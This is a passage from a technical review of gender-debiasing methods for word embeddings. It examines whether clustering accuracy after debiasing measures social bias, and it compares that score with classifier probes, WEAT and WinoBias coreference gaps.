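| 0 | about 50% |
| 0.2 | 69% |
| 0.4 | 85% |
| 0.6 | 96% |
| 0.8 | over 99% |

This calculation does not depend on what g means, so a direction from *rural* to *urban*, or one picked at random, would give the same results. A correlation of about 0.52 is enough to produce a clustering accuracy of 92.5%.

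In 300 dimensions, the effect depends on how much the embedding's spread differs between directions. If half the principal axes had twice the spread of the other half, a typical random direction would have a correlation of 0.6 with the direction along which the two groups still differ. A linear classifier could then label about 96% of the words correctly. K-means would probably do somewhat worse, because it has to find that direction without labels and could still split the words along a very wide unrelated axis.

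Wang and colleagues' clustering accuracies fit this explanation. They were still 74.3% for word2vec and 62.1% for GloVe after Hard Debias had removed all of the lean that defined the labels.

### Which direction would remove the clusters

In the two-axis case, deleting the direction of Sg instead of g would give the two groups the same average, and K-means would score about 50%. The words would keep about 35% of their original spread along g, so direct bias would not be zero. But their new positions along g would be uncorrelated with their old leanings.

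*LEACE* (2023) turns this idea into a general method for erasing a concept from vectors. It makes the covariance between the vectors and the labels zero while changing the vectors as little as possible. With two groups, this gives both the same average vector. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that equal averages are exactly the condition for "linear guardedness", which means that no linear classifier can predict the labels better than one that ignores the vectors.

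Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, tested a simple version called Mean Projection. They took the 7,500 GloVe words closest to *he* minus *she* and the 7,500 closest to *she* minus *he*, and removed the difference between the two groups' averages. After this single removal, a linear classifier was right 50.6% of the time, which is about chance.

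An older method reaches the same point in many steps. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They trained a linear classifier to predict the bias labels, removed the direction it used, and repeated this on what was left. After ten rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy was 54.4%, compared with 80.7% after they removed ten directions defined by hand-picked word pairs such as *she* and *he*. After 35 rounds, the V-measure of the K-means clusters had fallen from 1 to 0.003.

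*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) compares methods that each remove a single direction from GloVe. The V-measure was 1.0 before removal. It dropped sharply when the direction was found by training the projection against a classifier that predicts gender, and dropped less when the direction was the main axis of the word pairs or the first INLP direction.

Removing more axes of the gender pairs is a poor substitute for finding the right direction. As Kresin and colleagues removed more of these axes, the vectors moved steadily further from their original positions, and words tended to keep fewer of their old nearest neighbours. They also removed each axis on its own, and no single removal changed the WEAT score much. They did not run the clustering test, but the covariance argument suggests that extra axes may not help, because these axes describe how *she*-words differ from *he*-words,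 while the clusters depend on how the extreme neutral words differ from each other.

Removing a direction can make the clusters disappear and still leave a lot of information about the labels. A small neural network recovered the words' original leanings with 85.0% accuracy after INLP and 81.6% after Mean Projection. *MANCE* (2026), a paper on concept erasure in general, describes one way this can happen. Two groups can have the same average but different spread along some axis, and a nonlinear classifier can use that difference to tell them apart.

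### A control with other directions

A researcher can run the comparison with directions unrelated to gender in four steps:

1. Choose a control direction and take the 500 words at each end of it in the original embedding.
2. Debias the embedding for this direction exactly as for gender.
3. Cluster the 1,000 words and compute the accuracy.
4. Repeat this for about 100 directions and see where the gender score falls among the results.

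If 60 of the 100 control directions scored higher than gender, a score of 92.5% would be an ordinary result of selecting extreme words in that embedding. If only two did, gender would be unusually hard to remove. In both cases, the words' original gender leanings could still be recovered from the vectors, as Gonen and Goldberg concluded.

The control directions should resemble the gender direction as closely as possible. Differences between paired words, such as *rural* and *urban* or *morning* and *evening*, are a closer match than directions with random coordinates. The gender direction, *he* minus *she*, is also a difference between two real words, and such differences may align more with the axes along which the embedding varies most. To copy Gonen and Goldberg's procedure fully, a researcher would choose ten related pairs, use one pair to label the words and remove the main axis of all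 ten. The researcher would also exclude words that belong to the topic by definition, such as *countryside* for the rural direction, because the gender test excludes words like *mother*.

No published study seems to have used this control for clustering accuracy. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the difference vectors of ten gender word pairs with random vectors, but only to show that a single axis dominated the difference vectors and not the random ones.

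Haghighatkhah and colleagues came closest to a control for clustering accuracy, with one for two other measures, word similarity and WEAT. INLP had raised GloVe's correlation with human judgements of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489, which could have meant that gender was distorting the similarities. When they instead applied one Mean Projection followed by 34 random projections, the correlation averaged 0.478 over 500 runs. Random projections alone gave 0.447. They concluded that most of the improvement came from removing dimensions, whatever those dimensions represented. Random projections after Mean Projection also lowered WEAT scores about as much as INLP did. Without the control, both changes would have looked like effects of removing gender.

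### One method, several scores

Published scores for a single method vary so much that it is hard to know which one to compare a control with. *Word Embeddings via Causal Inference* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2021) provides a third set of results, also for 500 words per side. Its table includes gender-preserving debiasing (GP-GloVe), which uses a neural network to re-embed existing vectors.

| Embedding | Gonen and Goldberg | Wang and colleagues | Ding and colleagues |
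|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec after Hard Debias | 92.5% | 74.3% | – |
| GloVe after Hard Debias | – | 62.1% | 80.5% |
| GN-GloVe | 85.6% | 100% | 85.6% |
| GP-GloVe | – | 100% | 100% |

For Hard Debias, the labelling direction is the most likely cause of the gap between scores. Ding and colleagues labelled words with *he* minus *she*, as Gonen and Goldberg did, and both teams' scores are about 18 points higher than Wang and colleagues'. Different vectors are a less likely cause, because Ding's and Wang's teams appear to have started from the same GloVe embedding. Both describe one trained on Wikipedia with 322,636 words. Different exclusion lists could still have contributed.

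The labelling direction doesn't explain the results for GN-GloVe. GN-GloVe's training uses a direction averaged over many word pairs, which should be closer to Wang and colleagues' ten-pair direction than to *he* minus *she*. Wang and colleagues should therefore have gotten the lower score, but they got 100%. The vectors are also an unlikely cause, because Wang and colleagues used the same files as Gonen and Goldberg, released by GN-GloVe's developers. That leaves the details of the test, such as vector length, excluded words and K-means starting points. Rerunning the test on the released files with one setting changed at a time could show which of these is responsible.

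### Methods tuned to the test

Double-Hard Debias uses clustering accuracy as part of the debiasing method. Wang and colleagues suspected that word frequency distorts the gender direction, so they wanted to remove a frequency component before applying Hard Debias. The procedure subtracts the average vector and computes principal components. For each candidate component, it

1. removes the component from the 500 most male-leaning and the 500 most female-leaning words,
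2. applies Hard Debias to them,
3. runs K-means and records the clustering accuracy.

Double-Hard Debias then takes the component whose removal gave the lowest clustering accuracy, removes it from the whole vocabulary, and applies Hard Debias again. The removed component was the second for GloVe and the eighth for word2vec.

No step checks whether the chosen component represents frequency. The covariance argument gives another reason why removing it might lower the score. Let λᵢ be the variance along the embedding's i-th principal axis and gᵢ the component of g on that axis. The difference that remains after deleting g then has the component

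(λᵢ − g · Sg) gᵢ

on that axis, up to a constant factor. An axis with a large variance can thus account for much of the remaining difference even if g has only a small component on it. Removing that axis would lower the score whether it represented frequency, topic or anything else, and the same search would work for a *rural*–*urban* direction.

The low clustering scores are also partly training results, because the search used clustering accuracy to choose the component. It did not use WEAT, and the WEAT effect sizes on GloVe's career and family words are nearly the same for the two methods, at 1.55 after Hard Debias and 1.53 after Double-Hard Debias.

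Cluster-Debias doesn't run K-means during debiasing, but it targets the clustering test almost as directly as a method that does. Du and Joseph reasoned that gendered words spread out along a different direction from the one Hard Debias removes, so they removed the first principal component of the most biased words instead. K-means tends to split words along that component, and the 1,000 words they clustered probably came mostly from the same list, so a score near chance was likely. For words picked at the extremes of g, the first component also tends to lie near Sg, so Cluster-Debias removes roughly the direction that should be removed according to the covariance argument.

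Du and Joseph reported a clustering accuracy of 53% and a support vector machine accuracy of 80%. They also measured the correlation between the original bias of profession names and the leanings of their nearest neighbours. It was 0.74 after Cluster-Debias, compared with 0.82 for ordinary GloVe, so professions still had mostly the same kind of neighbours as before.

Du and Joseph then added a step before Cluster-Debias that re-embeds all the vectors with a method meant to flatten curved structure. The combination scored 55.6% on clustering, slightly worse than Cluster-Debias alone, but it removed much more of the information that the other two measures detect. The support vector machine's accuracy fell to 51.8% and the profession correlation fell to 0.38.

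The comparison with Hard Debias in Du and Joseph's results table needs correcting. They copied the baseline scores from Gonen and Goldberg and labelled Hard Debias's 92.5% as a GloVe result, but Gonen and Goldberg had measured it on word2vec. The row for undebiased GloVe mixes the two embeddings, with a clustering accuracy of 99.9% from word2vec and a profession correlation from GloVe. Cluster-Debias therefore appears to beat Hard Debias by almost 40 points. The advantage would be about 9 or 27 points against the GloVe scores that Wang and colleagues and Ding and colleagues found for Hard Debias. Even these figures are rough, because Du and Joseph describe their test words as the nearest neighbours of *he* and *she* rather than the words with the most extreme projections.

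### Changing the training text instead

Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested methods that change the training text and don't use the clusters. They started from counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a copy of the text with gendered words swapped, so that "the woman cleaned the kitchen" also appears as "the man cleaned the kitchen". Doubling the text gives it unnatural statistics, because nearly every word then occurs an even number of times. So instead of adding a copy, they swapped the gendered words in a random half of the documents, which they called counterfactual data substitution.

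Hall Maudslay and colleagues also swapped first names. An earlier version of augmentation had left a gendered word unchanged if it referred to a named person, to avoid sentences in which Elizabeth is a king. But if a text describes Tom as a powerful executive and calls him "he", this rule keeps the link between *he* and *executive* in both the original text and the altered copy. The researchers took the 2,500 most frequent names for each gender from US Social Security records and used an algorithm to pair male names with female names that were about as common and as specific to one gender. Pairing *James* with the much rarer *Sybil* would have distorted the frequencies, and pairing *Taylor* with *John* would often have turned one man's name into another. They used name-recognition software to leave words such as *rose* and *mark* unchanged when they were not names.

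Substitution with names reduced the V-measure by 58% on Gigaword and 39% on Wikipedia. To check whether the long list of names alone was enough, Hall Maudslay and colleagues gave the same name pairs to a version of Hard Debias that removes two axes. That version reduced the V-measure by only 11% on Gigaword and 1% on Wikipedia, so changing the contexts in which words appear seems to matter more than the size of the list.

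These reductions are smaller than INLP's, but they are better evidence that a method works on clusters it was not designed to break up. The test direction came from family words such as *boy* and *girl*, and the method used no bias labels for neutral words. However, retraining an embedding can change the clusters even if the text stays the same, so the comparison's baseline should include embeddings retrained on the original text with different random seeds.

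### What a sound comparison needs

A researcher who uses labels or clustering scores to design a debiasing method should first set aside some words for testing. *Shielded Representations* (2023), for example, splits the 15,000 most biased GloVe words into 7,350 for training the method, 3,150 for evaluating it during development and 4,500 for the final test. A random split can put *midfielder* in one set and *midfielders* in another, so keeping related words in the same set is safer.

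*Decision-Directed Data Decomposition* (Davis, Jackson and Lizotte, 2020) shows how much the choice of test words can matter. Its method resembles INLP but learns its directions from a list of masculine and feminine words. After six projections of a reduced Google News embedding, a support vector machine separated masculine from feminine words with 59.1% accuracy, while K-means reached 74.3% on the 1,000 most extreme words. For the full embedding, the figures were 51.5% and 68.2%. K-means gets no labels, so it would be surprising if it beat a trained classifier on the same words. The classifier seems to have used the kind of words from which the method learned its directions. If so, the projections removed gender from those words much more thoroughly than from the rest of the vocabulary.

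The researcher should start every method from the same original embedding, use the same test words and K-means settings, and rerun the baselines instead of copying published scores. If the labels come from *he* minus *she*, repeating the test with labels from the direction that the method removes is useful, because the difference between the two scores shows how much of the result comes from a mismatch between the directions. The researcher should also treat the control directions the same way as gender, including any tuning. For example, if they try ten components for gender and keep the best, they should do the same for every control direction.

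A trained classifier's accuracy should accompany the clustering score, because the two can rank debiasing methods differently. Ding and colleagues compared Hard Debias with half-sibling regression, which predicts the vectors of neutral words from those of gendered words and subtracts the prediction. K-means accuracy was 80.5% after Hard Debias and 94.1% after half-sibling regression, so Hard Debias looks much better by that measure. But a support vector machine predicted the words' original gender bias about equally well after both, with 90.7% and 90.6% accuracy.

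The comparison should also measure how much of the embedding's other information debiasing preserves. Replacing every vector with random numbers would reduce clustering accuracy to chance but make the embedding useless. Kresin and colleagues measured how far the vectors moved on average and what share of their nearest neighbours they kept. Haghighatkhah and colleagues checked the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words. Mean Projection and INLP had both reduced a linear classifier to chance accuracy, but Mean Projection changed 8 of the 120 neighbours and INLP changed 43.

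## Whether separated clusters amount to social bias

Researchers who compare debiasing methods usually treat lower clustering accuracy as better and chance level as ideal. But words with different meanings should lie apart in a useful embedding, and some would form two clusters even if the training text contained no stereotypes.

### Word sets that should separate

The clearest examples are the WEAT word sets that Lauscher and colleagues clustered. Before debiasing, K-means perfectly separated science words such as *physics* from art words such as *poetry* in fastText and GloVe, and separated flowers from insects almost as well. Lauscher and colleagues treat such scores as a measure of "implicit bias", but physics and poetry are different subjects, and a search program needs to distinguish them to be of much use.

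They concede in a footnote that one may want insects to seem as good or bad as flowers without making the two indistinguishable. The same reasoning applies to science and art. An embedding could have no link between science and men and still separate *physics* from *poetry*.

This happened in some of their own results. In fastText, two of their debiasing methods reduced the WEAT effect size for the association of science with men and art with women from 1.30 to 0.10 and 0.05, but clustering accuracy only fell from 100% to 99.8%. In German vectors, the effect size was 0.05 without any debiasing, and K-means still separated the translated words almost perfectly. WEAT is noisy with eight words per set, but gender is unlikely to explain such clear clusters when the measured association with gender is close to zero.

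### Topics in the gender lists

Gonen and Goldberg chose words by gender lean rather than topic, but their two groups probably differ in topic too. *Discovering and Categorising Language Biases in Reddit* (2020) found that in the Google News embedding, female-leaning words often concerned clothes, anatomy and appearance, while male-leaning words often concerned power, sport and crime.

Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, found a similar pattern in GloVe vectors trained on web text. For each gender, they took the 1,000 most frequent words with at least a medium lean towards it and divided them into 11 clusters with K-means. The female clusters included beauty, cooking, fashion, health and sexual content. The male clusters included technology companies, engineering, sport, religion and war, and one consisted of numbers, dates and measurements.

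Topic alone could therefore produce a high score. Suppose a list covers ten topics, with the same number of words in each. In five of them, 85% of the words lean male, and in the other five, 85% lean female. If K-means put the first five topics in one cluster and the rest in the other, it would score 85% without using any difference between male-leaning and female-leaning words on the same topic.

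Hall Maudslay and colleagues, who included Gonen, raised this objection in a paper that used the clustering test. They argue that the links between *man* and *engineer* and between *man* and *car* are both stereotypes, but that *engineer* and *car* may be close for reasons that have little to do with gender. They conclude that debiasing shouldn't necessarily remove every indirect association.

Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted debiasing to preserve meaningful associations within stereotyped categories, such as those among fashion words or among football words. If fashion words mostly lean female and football words mostly lean male, a method that does this will leave some of the clusters in place. Part of the 92.5% accuracy after Hard Debias may therefore reflect information that the method was meant to keep.

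Ding and colleagues propose a formal way to separate bias from acceptable gender associations. In their causal graphs, gender can influence a word's vector through a "resolving" variable, one whose link with gender people accept as non-discriminatory. Any path from gender to the word that doesn't pass through such a variable counts as unresolved bias. The male lean of *rookie* may therefore be harmless if we accept sport as a resolving variable, but otherwise it is bias. The graph doesn't show which variables we should accept. In their experiments, Ding and colleagues filled the resolving set with adjectives and nouns whose vectors were similar to the gender directions, which avoids judging each case but doesn't show that the influence is acceptable.

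An unbiased embedding should have the clustering accuracy that the words' meanings would produce without stereotypes. That accuracy would probably be close to chance if every topic on the word list had equally many male-leaning and female-leaning words. It is likely to be higher for the usual list, but nobody has measured how much higher.

### Measuring indirect stereotypes

George, Chew and Needell (2023) make a similar criticism in *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*. They think it is unclear how dispersed stereotyped words should be, because a word's stereotype is partly predictable from its ordinary meaning. They prefer to measure associations between specific groups of stereotyped words.

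One of their examples concerns *handsome* and *engineer*, which both occur more often with men. Suppose a text mentions twice as many male engineers as female ones, and calls the men handsome three times as often. If the rate for women is r, the rate for all engineers is

(2/3) · 3r + (1/3) · r = 7r/3

With equally many men and women it would be

(1/2) · 3r + (1/2) · r = 2r

which is 6/7 as high. One seventh of the association between the two words thus comes from the shortage of female engineers in the text. George and colleagues' debiasing method, Biased Indirect Relationship Modification (BIRM), makes corrections of this kind to the word counts before training.

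To measure indirect stereotypes, they run WEAT with adjectives in place of words like *he* and *she*. One attribute set has ten stereotypically masculine adjectives, such as *forceful* and *handsome*, and the other has eight feminine ones, such as *fussy* and *sentimental*. The target words are professions with high shares of men or women, or the usual mathematics, science and art words. The table gives median effect sizes over ten training runs for ordinary GloVe, BIRM and counterfactual data substitution (CDS), the text-swapping method that Hall Maudslay and colleagues introduced.

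| Test | GloVe | BIRM | CDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and art, with gendered words | 0.90 | 0.20 | −0.73 |
| Mathematics and art, with adjectives | 1.31 | 1.14 | 1.38 |
| Professions, with adjectives | 1.14 | 0.81 | 1.03 |

CDS reversed the direct stereotype but had little effect on the indirect ones. This is plausible, because swapping *he* and *she* leaves the phrase "handsome engineer" as common as before.

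The adjective test has an advantage over clustering because two groups of words can be far apart and still have an effect size of zero, if neither is closer to the masculine adjectives. But ordinary meaning can affect this test too. *Sentimental* suits poetry better than algebra, and people may call an officer *forceful* more often than a librarian because of the job. George and colleagues acknowledge that *carpenter* may be close to *strong* for reasons other than gender, and regard such associations as undesirable only in aggregate. Averaging over many words reduces the influence of odd cases, but it can't remove a difference in meaning that affects the whole list.

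### The résumé argument

Gonen and Goldberg defend their test on grounds that don't depend on how the clusters arose. They are less concerned about associations with words like *he* and *she* than about associations between implicitly gendered words. They give the example of a classifier that learns to rate résumés from past hiring decisions that favoured men. Even if it isn't given the applicants' gender, it can learn to favour words that are more common in men's résumés and extend that preference to similar words.

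Word vectors make it easier for a program to extend a bias from one word to similar words. Suppose an employer mostly hired people whose résumés mentioned *football* and rejected people whose résumés mentioned *netball*. A program that uses word vectors can learn from these decisions to reward *rugby* as well, because the vectors for *rugby* and *football* are close, whereas a program that treats words as unrelated symbols would learn nothing about *rugby*.

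A simple classifier could compare each new word with the average vector of the rewarded words and the average vector of the penalised ones. K-means also assigns each word to the nearer of two averages, so if its clusters match the gender labels for 92.5% of the words, a classifier trained on some of those words would probably sort most of the others by gender too. Gonen and Goldberg tested this kind of generalisation by training a support vector machine on 1,000 words. It predicted the original gender lean of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy in the Hard Debias embedding and 96.5% in GN-GloVe.

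It makes no difference to a rejected applicant whether *football* and *rugby* are close because of a stereotype or because both are sports. Fairness researchers call it indirect discrimination when a rule relies on features that aren't sensitive in themselves but still puts one group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intends it. By this reasoning, even the innocent link between *engineer* and *car* could do harm. Bolukbasi and colleagues took the term "indirect bias" from fairness research.

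The argument is a good reason to worry about separable words, but it doesn't show that the separation is itself a bias. In the example, the preference for men comes from the hiring decisions. If those decisions were fair, training on the same vectors wouldn't lead the classifier to favour *football*. Removing the clusters might not help much, because with enough résumés the classifier could learn to favour *rugby* directly, and it could also use gender information that K-means misses.

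The feature that spreads the preference also makes embeddings useful. An employer looking for nurses may want a program to recognise that *midwife* is related to *nurse*, even though both words lean female.

Direct associations can also matter more than Gonen and Goldberg suggest. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search for computer science students that finds two web pages identical except for the names John and Mary. If the embedding places computer science terms closer to male names, John's page ranks higher. This example and the résumé classifier are both hypothetical, so neither shows how often such harm occurs.

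### Three claims and the evidence for them

A researcher who reports high clustering accuracy as evidence of bias may be claiming that the words' gender lean can be recovered from their vectors, that this lean comes from stereotypes in the training text, or that it will cause harm.

The clustering score is direct evidence only about whether the lean of these words, as the labels define it, can be recovered from the embeddings. A score well above chance shows that it can, but a low score doesn't rule it out, because a trained classifier may still recover it.

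Zhang and colleagues consider it an open question whether bias measures detect stereotypes in the text, artefacts of the embedding process or noise. Artefacts do occur, since words in the shuffled Wikipedia text that Valentini and colleagues used still leaned male or female even though their contexts were random. A clustering score can't distinguish these causes, but other experiments can help.

Topic-matched word sets are the simplest option. The researcher picks the same number of male-leaning and female-leaning words from each topic, for example *surgeon* and *nurse* from medicine. In the ten-topic example, a split by topic would then score 50%, so broad topic alone could not explain a much higher score. Because surgeons and nurses do different work, the match can never be perfect, and a high score would not prove that stereotypes were responsible.

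Counterfactual corpora are a more direct test of what causes the clusters, because the researcher changes the text and trains a new embedding. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues swapped gendered words and names, they left the rest of the text unchanged, so football articles were still about football. The drop in V-measure therefore suggests that the contexts of gendered words and names contributed to the clusters. The remaining separation could come from topic or from phrases like "handsome engineer". Even the separation that disappeared may not all have come from stereotypes, since a newspaper that mostly covers men's football will often use *he* in its match reports.

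George and colleagues went further and planted a stereotype. They added 32,000 artificial sentences to three million real ones, each combining *he* or *she* with an invented adjective and an invented noun. Every invented word appeared three times as often with one pronoun as with the other. An adjective and a noun with the same lean appeared together 100 times, and a pair with opposite leans 60 times. This is the ratio we would expect if a writer chose the pronoun first and then picked the two words independently:

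(0.75² + 0.25²) / (2 × 0.75 × 0.25) = 0.625 / 0.375 = 100 / 60

The invented words had no meaning beyond their gendered usage, but the median WEAT effect size between the adjectives and the nouns was 1.998, almost the maximum of 2. Such usage alone can therefore create strong indirect associations. Real words also have topics, so the experiment doesn't show how much of their clustering comes from gendered usage. George and colleagues didn't run K-means on the invented words, but doing so would be a useful check, because the correct clusters and their cause are both known.

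A researcher can also trace a score back to individual documents. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, define a document's contribution as

contribution = bias with the full text − bias without the document

"Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings" estimates how much each training document contributes to an embedding's bias. Retraining the embedding once for every document would take far too long, so the paper uses an approximation for GloVe. Its predictions were very accurate for Simple English Wikipedia and for *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. The paper measures bias with WEAT, but its definition allows any score computed from the vectors. If researchers used clustering accuracy instead, they could read the documents that contribute most to it and see whether those documents contain stereotypes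 or ordinary sports reports.

The third claim, about harm, depends on how a program uses the vectors. To test it, a researcher could train the same résumé classifier with two embeddings with different clustering scores, then compare the two versions' decisions for equally qualified men and women.

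## How the score compares with other bias measures and with behaviour in applications

Researchers seldom report clustering accuracy on its own. Gonen and Goldberg reported it with the results of a trained classifier, a count of each word's gendered neighbours, and WEAT. Two later teams also used their embeddings in a language-processing program and tested it for bias, which allows a rough check of whether lower clustering accuracy goes with fairer behaviour.

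### A trained classifier

Gonen and Goldberg trained their support vector machine (SVM) on a random 1,000 of the 5,000 words with the strongest original lean, and tested it on the rest. The SVM measured the closeness of two vectors x and w with a radial basis function (RBF):

K(x, w) = exp(−γ ‖x − w‖²)

K is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart, and γ sets how quickly it falls. If a training word xᵢ has the label yᵢ = +1 for female-leaning or −1 for male-leaning, the SVM computes

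f(w) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, w) + b, summed over the training words

and predicts "female-leaning" when f(w) is positive. Training sets the weights αᵢ and the constant b. Nearby training words count most, so the boundary can curve around groups that the flat boundary of K-means would cut through.

| Debiasing method | K-means, before | K-means, after | SVM, before | SVM, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Debias | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 88.9% |
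| GN-GloVe | 100% | 85.6% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

The K-means results suggest that GN-GloVe removed more gender information than Hard Debias. The SVM results suggest the opposite, with accuracy falling by only two points for GN-GloVe. The comparison between the methods is rough, partly because 5,000 words are about 19% of the Hard Debias vocabulary but only 10% of the GN-GloVe vocabulary, so the Hard Debias list includes words closer to neutral. But the GN-GloVe results alone show that clustering accuracy can fall clearly while nearly all the labels remain recoverable.

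High SVM accuracy doesn't show that the gender difference is large, because an SVM can classify words using a difference too small to determine how K-means splits them.

### Gendered neighbours

The neighbour-counting measure for *nurse* is the number of its nearest neighbours in the debiased embedding that leaned male in the original embedding. Gonen and Goldberg correlated such counts with the words' original projections on the gender direction. The "before" column gives the same correlation with neighbours taken from the original embedding.

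| Words tested | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Debias, vocabulary | 0.741 | 0.686 |
| Hard Debias, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 |
| GN-GloVe, vocabulary | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| GN-GloVe, professions | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Most of the correlation remained after debiasing. The largest drop was for professions after Hard Debias, where the two measures' shared variance fell from 56% to 37%.

The neighbour count can reveal local patterns that a split into two clusters misses. In the earlier two-axis example, K-means stopped separating the words by gender once the other axis was wide enough. A word's nearest neighbours would still mostly share its label, because they have to be close to it on both axes. But the neighbour count doesn't separate stereotype from topic any better than clustering does. *Midfielder* will have male-leaning neighbours in any embedding that groups football words together.

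### WEAT after Double-Hard Debias

The clustering test, the SVM and the neighbour count all compare neutral words with each other after debiasing. WEAT compares them with gendered words or first names, so it can detect a link between *salary* and *John* that the other tests would miss. Gonen and Goldberg used first names in all three of their WEAT tests because the debiasing methods already handle words like *girl* and *brother* well. All three associations remained significant after both Hard Debias and GN-GloVe, although the one for science and arts was barely significant after Hard Debias (p = 0.047).

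Wang and colleagues ran the same three tests, also with names. The table compares their effect sizes with their clustering accuracies for 500 words per side.

| Embedding | Clustering accuracy | Career and family | Mathematics and arts | Science and arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 100% | 1.81 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| GN-GloVe | 100% | 1.82 | 1.21 | 1.02 |
| GloVe after Hard Debias | 62.1% | 1.55 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
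| GloVe after Double-Hard Debias | 55.5% | 1.53 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| word2vec | 99.3% | 1.89 | 1.82 | 1.57 |
| word2vec after Hard Debias | 74.3% | 1.80 | 1.57 | 0.83 |
| word2vec after Double-Hard Debias | 52.3% | 1.73 | 1.51 | 0.68 |

Although Double-Hard Debias brought clustering close to chance, the career and family effect in GloVe still has a p-value of 0.0002. Only two or three of the 12,870 ways to divide the 16 words into two equal sets would give a stronger association. In word2vec, the mathematics and arts effect is nearly the same after Hard Debias and Double-Hard Debias, despite the large difference in clustering accuracy. GN-GloVe has the same clustering accuracy as GloVe but more than twice the mathematics and arts effect.

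Part of the disagreement comes from the word lists. The 16 career and family words aren't necessarily among the 1,000 that K-means clusters, and male and female names can differ in ways that the gender direction doesn't capture. The effect size can also miss an improvement because it is a difference divided by a standard deviation, so it would stay the same if debiasing halved every association. Researchers should also report the undivided difference.

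### Coreference resolution and WinoBias

Coreference resolution means working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. WinoBias, a 2018 set of test sentences covering 40 occupations, checks whether a program does this as well when a pronoun goes against an occupational stereotype as when it fits one.

One sentence in WinoBias is "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." *He* refers to the physician, in line with the stereotype. The anti-stereotyped version has *she* instead, and the right answer is still the physician. Resolving the pronoun in these type-1 sentences requires an understanding of the situation. In type-2 sentences, the grammar is enough. In "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient", *him* can't be the secretary, because English would then require *himself*.

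The bias score is the difference

gap = F1 on stereotyped sentences − F1 on anti-stereotyped sentences

where F1 combines the share of the program's links that are correct with the share of correct links that it finds. A program that ignored gender would have a gap of zero.

Wang and colleagues trained a neural coreference system with each of eight GloVe-based embeddings. GP-GN-GloVe is GN-GloVe after gender-preserving debiasing, and Strong Hard Debias is the version of Hard Debias that also changes gendered words.

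| Embedding | Clustering accuracy | Type-1 gap | Type-2 gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 100% | 29.0 | 15.2 |
| GP-GloVe | 100% | 20.0 | 8.6 |
| Hard Debias | 62.1% | 19.7 | 2.3 |
| GP-GN-GloVe | 100% | 15.0 | 9.2 |
| GN-GloVe | 100% | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Strong Hard Debias | 62.1% | 10.4 | 3.6 |
| GN-GloVe without its gender coordinate | 99.7% | 10.2 | 6.7 |
| Double-Hard Debias | 55.5% | 7.7 | 0.9 |

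These are the published gaps, although the two GloVe scores behind the 29.0 (77.7 and 48.2) actually differ by 29.5.

Clustering accuracy doesn't rank the embeddings in the same order as their type-1 gaps. GN-GloVe without its gender coordinate has about half the gap of Hard Debias, even though K-means separates its words almost perfectly. The five embeddings with clustering accuracies of 99.7% or more have gaps ranging from 10.2 to 29.0.

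The type-2 gaps agree much better with clustering accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.93 compared with 0.65 for type 1. But the three embeddings with low clustering accuracy are all variants of Hard Debias, so the agreement may only mean that removing the gender direction helps with type-2 sentences.

Pronouns could explain some of the type-1 results, because k-means clusters only neutral words, while a coreference system also uses the vectors for *he* and *she*. Strong Hard Debias also changes the pronoun vectors, and its gap is 9.3 points smaller than that of Hard Debias. This difference comes either from the gendered words or from training noise, and in either case no test that leaves those words out could have predicted it.

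Du and Joseph ran the same kind of experiment. They report one gap per embedding, apparently averaged over the two sentence types. The gap is 20.5 for GloVe, 14.4 for Hard Debias and 15.9 for GN-GloVe. They copied the clustering scores for these three embeddings from Gonen and Goldberg, so a comparison is possible only for the four embeddings they clustered themselves. MDR, which is used alone or before another method, is the re-embedding step meant to flatten curved structure.

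| Embedding | Clustering accuracy | SVM accuracy | Profession–neighbour correlation | WinoBias gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster-Debias | 53% | 80% | 0.74 | 18.4 |
| MDR-Cluster | 55.6% | 51.8% | 0.38 | 13.9 |
| MDR-Hard | 91.5% | 86% | 0.38 | 13.6 |
| MDR alone | 100% | 99% | 0.88 | 17.9 |

Of the four embeddings, Cluster-Debias has the lowest clustering accuracy but the largest WinoBias gap. MDR-Hard has the smallest gap, but K-means still matches 91.5% of the labels. The correlation between professions' original bias and their neighbours tracks the gap better, since it is lowest for the two embeddings with small gaps. This is plausible because WinoBias is also about occupations, but four embeddings are too few to establish it.

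Both papers give a single figure per embedding without a range, so some of the differences could come from randomness in training. Scores also depend on the experimental setup. With ordinary GloVe, the coreference system scored 66.5 on standard text in Wang and colleagues' experiment and 72.5 in Du and Joseph's. A difference of 0.3 points, as between MDR-Hard and MDR-Cluster, means very little.

Embeddings with lower bias scores can also perform worse in other applications. When Du and Joseph used MDR-Cluster to classify film reviews as positive or negative, accuracy on one of two datasets fell from 80.9% with GloVe to 68.5%.

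### Do embedding measures predict behaviour?

Researchers call measures computed from the vectors *intrinsic* and measures of an application's behaviour *extrinsic*. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) is the largest early comparison of the two. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues trained hundreds of models to test whether WEAT predicts extrinsic bias. They made word2vec and fastText embeddings more or less biased by removing stereotyped or anti-stereotyped sentences from the training text, or by moving word pairs such as *she* and *housekeeper* apart or together in the finished embedding. They then measured WinoBias gaps in English and gaps in hate speech detection in English and Spanish.

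Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no correlation that held across all conditions. For coreference, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with the performance gap in word2vec but none in fastText. For English hate speech, the correlation with the recall gap was positive when they changed the finished embedding and negative when they changed the training text. They advise researchers to test applications directly.

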